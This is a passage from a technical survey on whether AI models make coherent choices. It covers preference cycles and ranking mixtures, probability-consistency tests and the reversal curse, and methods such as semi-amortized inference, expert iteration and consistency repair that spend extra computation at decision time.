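| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.039 (2.8) | 0.038 (1.9) | 0.030 (3.0) | 0.055 (4.5) |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.026 (3.9) | 0.012 (2.0) | 0.017 (2.2) | 0.019 (2.0) |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.033 (1.0) | 0.011 (3.1) | 0.011 (1.0) | 0.031 (1.0) |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 0.086 (2.9) | 0.017 (1.0) | 0.0002 (1.1) | – (3.0) |

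The excess is often small. For Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations, it is statistically significant but far too small to matter in practice. OLMo 3 7B, the smallest model, has the largest excess in every task.

A deficit also doesn't always mean a cycle. Chawla and colleagues count Mazeika's model among those their test rules out, but that model lets the noise differ between outcomes. Suppose the average utilities of A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0, and their variances are 0.5, 0.5 and 8.5. The model's formula then gives an 84% chance of preferring A to B, 63% for B to C and 75% for A to C. The deficit is 0.09, even though these preferences follow the order A, B, C and contain no cycle.

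However, unequal noise can't explain every case. GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete, the last by a wide margin. In Mazeika's model, the outcome with the higher average utility is always chosen more than half the time, so majority choices can't form a cycle like this one.

Chawla and colleagues suggest that such cycles come from combining several consistent rankings, much as a vote can produce a cycle even when each voter's ranking is consistent. In their mixture, the model draws one ranking at random for each comparison and chooses by it, with some noise. The mixture predicted held-out pairs at least as well as a single ranking in most cases, with the largest improvements on moral dilemmas and half-lives.

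The same analysis found three rankings in human answers to the moral dilemmas. One, with 59% of the weight, protected children and pregnant women, while another, with 26%, protected doctors and executives. Gemma 4 31B had a single ranking, which resembled the first.

On factual questions, the extra rankings look more like confusion. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third by population in two rankings with a combined weight of 41%, but 41st in the ranking with the most weight. City populations are public, so the model could have seen them in training, yet it seems to have learned inconsistent information about Denver.

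The mixture doesn't account for all of the excess deficits. In eight cases in the table, the mixture needed only one ranking, but the excess deficits were still significant. In simulations, the method recovered up to four rankings reliably but did worse with five, so the values of 4.9 are uncertain. The mixture also combines data from all four prompts without recording which prompt produced each choice, so some of the rankings may reflect differences in wording. Chawla and colleagues add that they can't distinguish several rankings from noise that is correlated across comparisons, and that they have no independent evidence that the rankings exist inside the models.

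Some cycles are too strong to be produced by any mixture of rankings. A ranking can be consistent with at most two of the choices A over B, B over C, and C over A, so the probabilities of these choices in a mixture can't add up to more than 2. A model that made each choice 90% of the time would have a total of 2.7, which is over this limit.

Even if every ranking in the mixture is consistent, the agent is still open to a money pump. Suppose it judges the three job offers by pay, location or interest, picking one criterion at random for each decision. It then accepts each of the dean's $20 swaps with probability 2/3, losing an average of $13.33 per proposed swap for as long as the proposals continue. If it used one criterion throughout, it would stop after at most two swaps. A mixture therefore gives coherent behavior only if the agent uses the same ranking for the whole sequence of decisions.

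### Probabilities of related statements

Richardson and colleagues found some of the clearest cases in which larger models were less consistent. They tested pretrained models with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters on facts such as "a golden retriever is a dog", "every dog is a mammal" and "a golden retriever is a mammal". The transitivity test requires the third statement to follow from the first two, and the implication test requires it to follow from the first alone. The negation test requires a model to accept a word in either a sentence or its negation, but not both. The table gives the share of examples on which each model did better than chance.

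| Model | Transitivity | Implication | Negation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million | 81.0% | 79.7% | 18.5% |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 40.4% | 45.2% | 19.2% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 52.7% | 68.7% | 23.1% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 35.2% | 50.0% | 22.7% |
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion | 76.4% | 82.8% | 17.2% |
| Qwen3, 14 billion | 56.4% | 64.1% | 20.9% |

The test's design partly explains this pattern. Let p be the probability the model gives to "dog" after "A golden retriever is a", and q the probability of "mammal", both adjusted for the number of plausible next words. As in the daffodil example, the implication fails with probability p(1 − q). A model passes if this value is below 0.25, the result when p = q = 0.5. A model that gives both words a low probability therefore passes easily. For example, p = 0.1 and q = 0.05 give 0.095, which passes even though q should be at least as large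 as p.

Larger models gave more probability to the specific word than to the general one. In the Gemma family, the average of q − p fell from 0.17 in the smallest model to −0.24 in the largest. These are probabilities for the next word, so "dog" and "mammal" compete even though both statements can be true. A model can therefore give "dog" more probability without holding the incoherent belief that a golden retriever is more likely to be a dog than a mammal. People probably write "dog" more often in this sentence, so a model that predicts text better can do worse on the test. The adjustment doesn't correct for this, because it changes the odds of both words by the same factor.

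Richardson and colleagues warn against concluding that larger models reason worse. The test reads probabilities directly, so sampling noise doesn't affect the results, and the facts are familiar enough that they were probably in the training data. The results show that learning the facts does not make next-word probabilities behave like probabilities of truth. They are weaker evidence about what a larger model would answer if someone asked whether a golden retriever is a mammal.

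Falck and colleagues (2024) tested whether models update their predictions coherently as they read a series of examples. A Bayesian reasoner's current prediction must equal the average of its possible predictions after the next observation, weighted by how likely it thinks each observation is. The encoder that was open to a Dutch book in the medical example broke this rule, because its predictions after a second test averaged 0.45 instead of 0.5.

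Falck and colleagues found violations of this condition in the language models of the time and concluded that the models' predictions from examples were not Bayesian. Because the researchers could generate the series themselves, a model couldn't pass by reproducing memorized answers. The condition applies only when the order of the observations carries no information, and a language model may treat the order as informative even when it isn't.

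### Facts learned in one direction

A model may learn two things separately and still fail to connect them. In 2023, Berglund and colleagues named one such failure the *reversal curse*. They fine-tuned models on invented facts of the form "A is B", such as that a named person composed a particular piece of music. The models could complete the sentence in the order they had learned it, but when asked who composed the piece, they did no better than chance. Because the facts were invented, the models' training data could not have included the reversed versions.

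Premise 4 fails here on the simplest new combination, since both names were familiar and only their order was new. The failure is also in what training stores in the weights. When a prompt includes the statement "A is B", models can usually answer the reversed question using that text.

Akyürek and colleagues' consistency method later reduced the problem, though much less for names and descriptions than for parents and children. It worked by adding related statements to the training data. A model that learns a fact in both directions can answer both questions, but someone has to add the second direction to the data or have the model generate it.

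Tests of choice seldom control for training in this way. To test whether a model's preferences extend to new combinations, researchers would have to teach it about each option separately, keep certain pairs out of its training, and then check its choices on those pairs for cycles. Zhou and colleagues did the equivalent with sums of images in small networks. Chawla and colleagues held out pairs of items, but only from their statistical model, so their test measures how well the fitted rankings predict a language model's choices, not how the language model handles unfamiliar pairs.

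### Errors in long tasks

In a long task, a model makes many choices that depend on one another, so an early mistake can affect everything after it. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) asked whether models' failures in such tasks are systematic or random. It divides the average error over repeated attempts into *bias*, the part that is the same every time, and *variance*, the part that changes between attempts.

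The paper defines incoherence as the share of a model's error that is due to variance. Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always answers 13 has a mean squared error of 9, all from bias, so its incoherence is 0. A model that answers 7 half the time and 13 the other half has the same error, but all from variance, so its incoherence is 1.

The paper found that errors became more random as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Larger models were more consistent on easy tasks, but not reliably so on hard ones. This suggests that a failure late in a long task is more likely to come from incoherent behavior than from pursuit of a wrong goal.

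This measure can give different results from the tests for cycles. A model that follows a sensible plan in each attempt, but a different plan every time, has high variance even though it never contradicts itself within an attempt. A model that always makes the same cyclic choices has no variance, so it counts as coherent on this measure. The agent that ran past the coin in CoinRun would also count as coherent, because it made the same mistake each time.

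## Spending computation again at decision time

A policy can treat the output of one forward pass as a first guess and spend more computation on it when the decision is important or the guess looks doubtful. Decisions then no longer take the fixed amount of computation described in the argument, but they may still take much less than working out every answer from scratch.

### A good guess and a few corrections

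*Semi-amortized inference* applies this idea to beliefs. Kim, Wiseman and colleagues (2018), in *Semi-Amortized Variational Autoencoders*, train an encoder together with the corrections that follow it:

1. The encoder takes an observation and returns the settings of a distribution, such as its means and variances.
2. The method finds the direction in which a small change to these settings would raise the ELBO fastest, and takes a step that way. It repeats this K times, usually 10 or 20.
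3. Training adjusts the weights to raise the ELBO reached after the last step.

Because of step 3, the encoder learns to give starting points from which a few corrections work well, even if they aren't the best possible first guesses.

The encoder gave a 0.7 probability of illness after two positive tests, when the right answer was 0.8. Gradient ascent on the ELBO can reduce this error. If q is the encoder's answer, the derivative of the ELBO with respect to q is ln 4 − ln[q/(1 − q)]. With a step size of 0.1, three steps move the answer from 0.70 to 0.754, 0.781 and then 0.792. The Dutch book that cost this agent 5 cents would now cost it about 0.4 cents.

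In a test with a fixed decoder, Kim and colleagues measured how far each method's average ELBO fell below the estimated best possible value. An ordinary encoder fell short by 2.1 nats, and 20 steps of search from a random start fell short by 2.7. Combining the two reduced the gap to 0.5.

The gains were smaller on text. On a collection of questions and answers from Yahoo, Kim and colleagues measured *perplexity*, roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between, so lower is better. The semi-amortized variational autoencoder scored 60.4, compared with 62.5 for the standard version and 61.6 for an ordinary language model with no hidden variables.

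Corrections worked best when the model had been trained with them. Kim and colleagues ran 40 steps of search for each test input on an ordinary variational autoencoder, and its perplexity improved only from 62.7 to 62.3. The semi-amortized model also gained nothing from more steps than it had used in training, so a designer can't count on adding steps later to improve accuracy. Training is also slower, because the effect of every update has to be traced back through all the corrections. Unless Kim and colleagues limited the size of the updates, the model came to depend on the corrections and the encoder's first guesses were poor.

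### Search that trains the network

*Expert iteration* uses the extra computation during training. *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017) describes it as a cycle between a tree search, called the expert, and a network, called the apprentice. The expert finds good moves in many positions, and the apprentice learns to imitate them. The improved apprentice then guides the next round of search toward promising moves, so the expert finds better moves for the apprentice to learn from.

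The method combines search with a network because a search finds a strong move in one position but its result doesn't carry over to the next, whereas a network can generalize. *Policy Gradient Search* (2019) also compares the method with ordinary policy improvement, which looks one step ahead, as a Bellman backup does, while the search expert looks many steps ahead before the network learns from it. AlphaZero works this way. After training, its network can play without the search and still use what it learned, but it is hundreds of Elo points weaker than with it.

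In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) measured how much search training replaces in Hex, a game in which two players compete to connect opposite sides of a board. Jones trained about 200 networks of different sizes by AlphaZero's method and varied how much search they used when playing. On a 9×9 board, training with ten times as much compute reduced the search needed for the same strength by a factor of about 15, until the search covered only a single position.

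This rate implies how to divide a budget. Let T be the cost of training, s the cost of search per move and N the number of moves the program will ever make. At a fixed strength, s is proportional to 1/T^1.18, because 10^1.18 is about 15. The total cost T + N·s is then lowest when

T = 1.18 · N · s,

so training should cost slightly more than all the searches together. Playing with no search at all is cheapest only if N is so large that this formula would shrink the search to one position.

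Jones was surprised that training could replace search so easily, since a search has to find a good move in only one position and training has to do so for all of them. But the exchange rate is an average over games between similar networks, on boards small enough for perfect play, so it doesn't cover positions that such games never reach. KataGo also learned from its own searches, and the adversary still led it into positions that it misjudged even with a very large amount of search. The exchange rate for a language model that reasons in text could be quite different.

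### Repairing answers after the network gives them

Some systems leave the network unchanged and check its answers for contradictions. Nye, Tessler and colleagues (2021) did this for stories in *Improving Coherence and Consistency in Neural Sequence Models with Dual-System, Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning*. A language model proposes the next sentence, a second model translates it into a formal statement, and a hand-written program compares the statement with a record of the story so far. If Daniel has picked up the apple, the program rejects "Mary dropped the apple there" and the language model proposes another sentence.

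In simple stories of this kind, the program rejected 53.1% of the sentences that GPT-3 proposed. The system therefore needed about 2.1 proposals for each sentence it kept, and it had to translate every proposal. In more natural stories about families, with up to ten tries per sentence, the share of stories without a detected error rose from 36.4% to 93.5%.

That last figure came from the checker, so Nye and colleagues also asked people to compare sentences it had rejected with their replacements. People preferred the replacement 84% of the time when the story's opening came from a dataset and 79% when the system had written it. Preferences were close to even when a general-purpose network did the checking, so the improvement depended on rules written by hand for one small subject.

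A checker also can't select an answer the network never generates. In another experiment, a network had to turn commands such as "walk to the big square" into a sequence of steps on a grid. It also predicted where the walk should end, and the system accepted only sequences that led there. This check raised accuracy from 57.2% to 74.7% on ordinary test commands. When the target lay in a direction that training had not covered, accuracy stayed at practically zero, even though the system could sample up to 50 sequences.

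*Enhancing Self-Consistency and Performance of Pre-Trained Language Models through Natural Language Inference* (Mitchell, Noh and colleagues, 2022) introduced ConCoRD, a solver-based method that doesn't use hand-written rules. Calanzone and colleagues later compared it with their trained model. ConCoRD collects candidate answers to a batch of questions, and a second network estimates which answers entail or contradict one another. A solver then looks for the combination of answers with the highest score. The score is the product of the chosen answers' odds, multiplied, for each relation the combination breaks, by one minus the second network's confidence in that relation.

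In one of the paper's examples, a model's most likely answer is Tbilisi for both the capital of Georgia and the capital of Afghanistan. Suppose it gives Tbilisi a probability of 0.9 for Georgia and 0.6 for Afghanistan, with 0.4 for Kabul, and the second network is 90% confident that one city can't be both capitals. The solver scores each pair of answers by multiplying their odds, and multiplies by 0.1 if the pair is contradictory. Answering Tbilisi twice scores 9 × 1.5 × 0.1 = 1.35, while Tbilisi and Kabul score 9 × 0.67 = 6, so the solver keeps the more confident answer and changes the Afghanistan answer to Kabul.

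On yes-or-no questions about facts, ConCoRD raised a model's combined score for precision and recall from 0.83 to 0.91, and the share of applicable rules it satisfied from 83.5% to 92.0%. When human-collected rules replaced the second network's estimates, consistency was slightly higher (93.4%), but the combined score was only 0.86. ConCoRD requires more computation for each batch. For example, 100 questions with two candidate answers each produce 19,800 potentially conflicting pairs of answers to different questions.

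### Repairing forecasts

Inconsistency between probabilities requires a finer measure than inconsistency between true-or-false answers. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) treats forecasts as prices and measures their inconsistency by the profit a trader could guarantee. A trader who moves the price of a claim from p to p′ earns ln p′ − ln p dollars if the claim turns out true, and ln(1 − p′) − ln(1 − p) if it turns out false.

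Suppose a forecaster gives an event a probability of 0.5 and its negation 0.6. A trader who moves the prices to 0.45 and 0.55 earns about one cent whether or not the event happens. In general, if the forecasts for an event and its negation are p and q, the largest guaranteed profit is

−2 ln[√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q)].

The profit is zero when p + q = 1. Forecasts of 0.89 and 0.01 also add up to 0.1 less than 1, but they give a profit of 5.7 cents because the same gap matters more when one forecast is close to 0 or 1.

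Paleka and colleagues applied ten checks of this kind, including negation, paraphrase and conditional probability. They counted a check as failed if the guaranteed profit was at least a cent. On questions from prediction markets, o1-mini, an early reasoning model, failed 58% of the negation checks and 56% of the paraphrase checks.

The trader's calculation also produces consistent prices, which a system can use to repair forecasts. The system writes a related question, asks the forecaster both questions, and returns the adjusted price for the original. The repaired forecasts can still be inconsistent, even between paraphrases. For example, if a forecaster gives 0.5 to a question, 0.6 to its paraphrase and 0.7 to a paraphrase of that paraphrase, the repaired forecasts for the first two are about 0.55 and 0.65.

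Repeating the repair on its own outputs reduces the disagreement, but each round multiplies the number of queries by the number of questions in the group. If answers aren't stored, four rounds take 2⁴ = 16 queries for a pair and 4⁴ = 256 for a group of four. Paleka and colleagues tested only a few setups because the method needs so many queries.

In experiments with GPT-4o-mini, repairing forecasts to satisfy a consistency check made the forecaster more consistent on that check, and more so with each round. Repairing for negation and paraphrase together also worked. But neither consistency on other checks nor forecast accuracy reliably improved. Models with more consistent conditional probabilities had also been more accurate, with a correlation of up to 0.92, but this may be because better models are better at both.

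ConCoRD did improve accuracy, perhaps because it compared answers to questions about different facts. If a model gives high probability to a sparrow being a bird and to birds having feet, those answers are evidence about whether a sparrow has feet. A paraphrase or negation is about the same event as the original question, so comparing the answers mostly averages out noise.

Paleka and colleagues suggest training a model on its own repaired forecasts, in the style of AlphaZero. This would be expert iteration for coherence, with the extra queries made during training. The model would still learn only the relations that the repair covers.

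### Habits that outlast their purpose

Animal experiments can cleanly distinguish a stored answer from a computed one. In the early 1980s, the psychologists Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson published work in which rats learned to press a lever for food. The experimenters then *devalued* the food by making the rats ill after they ate it, away from the lever. Finally, they gave the rats the lever again, but pressing it no longer delivered food.

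After learning that the food made them ill, rats with moderate training pressed the lever less than rats whose food had kept its value. Rats with much more training pressed about as often as those whose food had kept its value, although they no longer wanted the food. The lever delivered nothing in the test, so the rats couldn't learn by tasting the food again that pressing had become pointless. They had to infer this from two things they already knew, that pressing brings food and that the food makes them ill. The overtrained rats knew both but acted on a stored value.

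Q-learning has the same weakness. Suppose the stored value of pressing is 5, and the food is now worth −1. An agent that traces the consequences of pressing stops at once, but one that relies on the stored value must press and receive less than that value predicts before the value changes. If each unrewarded press lowers the value by a tenth, it is still 2.4 after seven presses.

Nathaniel Daw, Yael Niv and Peter Dayan proposed in 2005 that the brain has both a planning system and a habit system, and that the system whose estimates are less uncertain takes control. Planning makes good use of limited experience, but each step of a long calculation can add error. The habit system's stored values are unreliable at first and become precise after many rewarded lever presses. So planning should control behavior early in training and habit should control it later, which matches how the rats behaved.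 Planning should also keep control for longer when an action is only a step away from its result.

This rule is sensible in a stable world, but it can fail after devaluation. The uncertainty of a stored value reflects how much past rewards varied. Spoiling the food somewhere else doesn't change that uncertainty, so it stays low even though the habit system's stored value is now wrong.

### Recognizing when to recompute

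Recomputing an answer is worthwhile when the resources it uses are worth less than the probability that the stored answer is wrong times the loss the error would cause. If the computation uses resources worth 1 unit and a mistake loses 100 units, the agent should recompute whenever that probability is above 1%. It is difficult to estimate the probability without doing the computation.

Suppose 1% of situations need a new answer, and a detector flags 80% of them, along with 10% of the others. The agent then recomputes in 10.7% of cases. If a forward pass takes 1 unit of compute and direct optimization takes 100, the average decision takes 11.7 units, far less than if the agent recomputed every time. But the agent still uses a wrong stored answer in 0.2% of all decisions, because those situations looked familiar to the detector, and an opponent would look for them.

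A network's own confidence is one possible way to detect when it needs more computation. Van Bergen and Kriegeskorte describe a recurrent image classifier that runs until its confidence passes a threshold. With different thresholds, it could match the accuracy of three feedforward networks using about the same average amount of computation. This works if the network is unsure when it is likely to be wrong. The encoder trained only on simulations did not meet this condition, because it was overconfident on unfamiliar observations.

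When the world changes, stored answers become unreliable even in familiar situations. In the earlier break-even example, an encoder had to answer about 10,100 queries before it saved as much computation as its training used. If the facts behind its answers change every 5,000 queries and each change requires full retraining, the encoder never reaches that point, and direct optimization uses less computation overall.

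Stored answers can remain useful when the world changes at a steady rate, since an agent can keep adding new ones. Suppose it adds 100 solved cases a month and 1% of its valid answers go out of date each month. The number of valid answers then levels off at 10,000. If the rate suddenly rises to 10%, only about 3,500 are still valid after a year, and the number eventually falls to 1,000. Computing answers on the spot therefore becomes more valuable when change speeds up, but an agent that relies on habit may not notice the faster change.

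### Whether reasoning makes language models more coherent

Reasoning models spend computation at decision time by writing out intermediate steps before they answer. Each token of reasoning takes another forward pass, so an answer with 1,000 tokens of reasoning uses at least 1,000 passes. Many models can also answer with this reasoning switched off, so researchers can directly compare the same model's answers with and without it.

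In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) made this comparison on three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5.4. They took outcomes from the list that Mazeika and colleagues had used and wrote seven versions of each, from worst to best. For example, the versions of an outcome about a polluted river might range from slightly cleaner water to a full recovery. The models then chose between each version and each of 30 fixed alternatives, 20 times per pair.

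If a model prefers an outcome to some alternative, it should also prefer an improved version of the outcome to that alternative. Otherwise its preferences form a cycle, since it also prefers the improved version to the original. Ajayi and colleagues therefore checked whether a model ever chose an outcome in a smaller share of trials as the outcome improved. The table gives the percentage of seven-version sequences in which that share never fell.

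| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Reasoning helped at every size, and the smallest model with reasoning did better than the largest without it. But at least a quarter of the sequences still contained a reversal. The test is strict, because one small dip anywhere in six steps counts as a failure. If the steps were independent and equally difficult, Nano's improvement would mean that the share of steps without a fall rose from about 80% to 91%.

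When Ajayi and colleagues turned reasoning on, they also changed the prompt format, so the extra computation may not explain the whole difference. AI models also wrote the versions and helped judge which was better, so some apparent reversals could be reasonable disagreements with those judgments, even though Ajayi and colleagues kept only 100 of 146 sets after an audit.

Size did not reliably help within the family, since Mini beat the full model with reasoning on or off. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) found a clearer trend across 20 models, in which more capable models had fewer cyclic preferences among Quora questions (a correlation of −0.67). The correlation weakened to −0.60 after the study excluded models that strongly favored one position in the prompt. In a similar analysis of work tasks, the correlation after this exclusion was only −0.25, too weak to distinguish from chance. Some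 of the apparent gain in coherence may therefore come from models becoming less sensitive to order, which is still an improvement for an agent that sees each question in only one order.

Extra reasoning can also make individual answers worse. *BrainBench* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 on commonsense questions with and without extended thinking. Thinking raised accuracy on questions about social intent by 26.7 and 33.3 percentage points respectively, but lowered it in several other categories.

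A model that reasons about one choice at a time still doesn't compare it with its other choices. Its answers are consistent only if it gives the same considerations the same weight each time. Reasoning may make this more likely by bringing out a consideration that a quick answer would miss, such as that one outcome is better than another in the only respect that matters. Ajayi and colleagues propose using their test as a reward in training, so that a model might learn to make consistent choices with less reasoning about each one.
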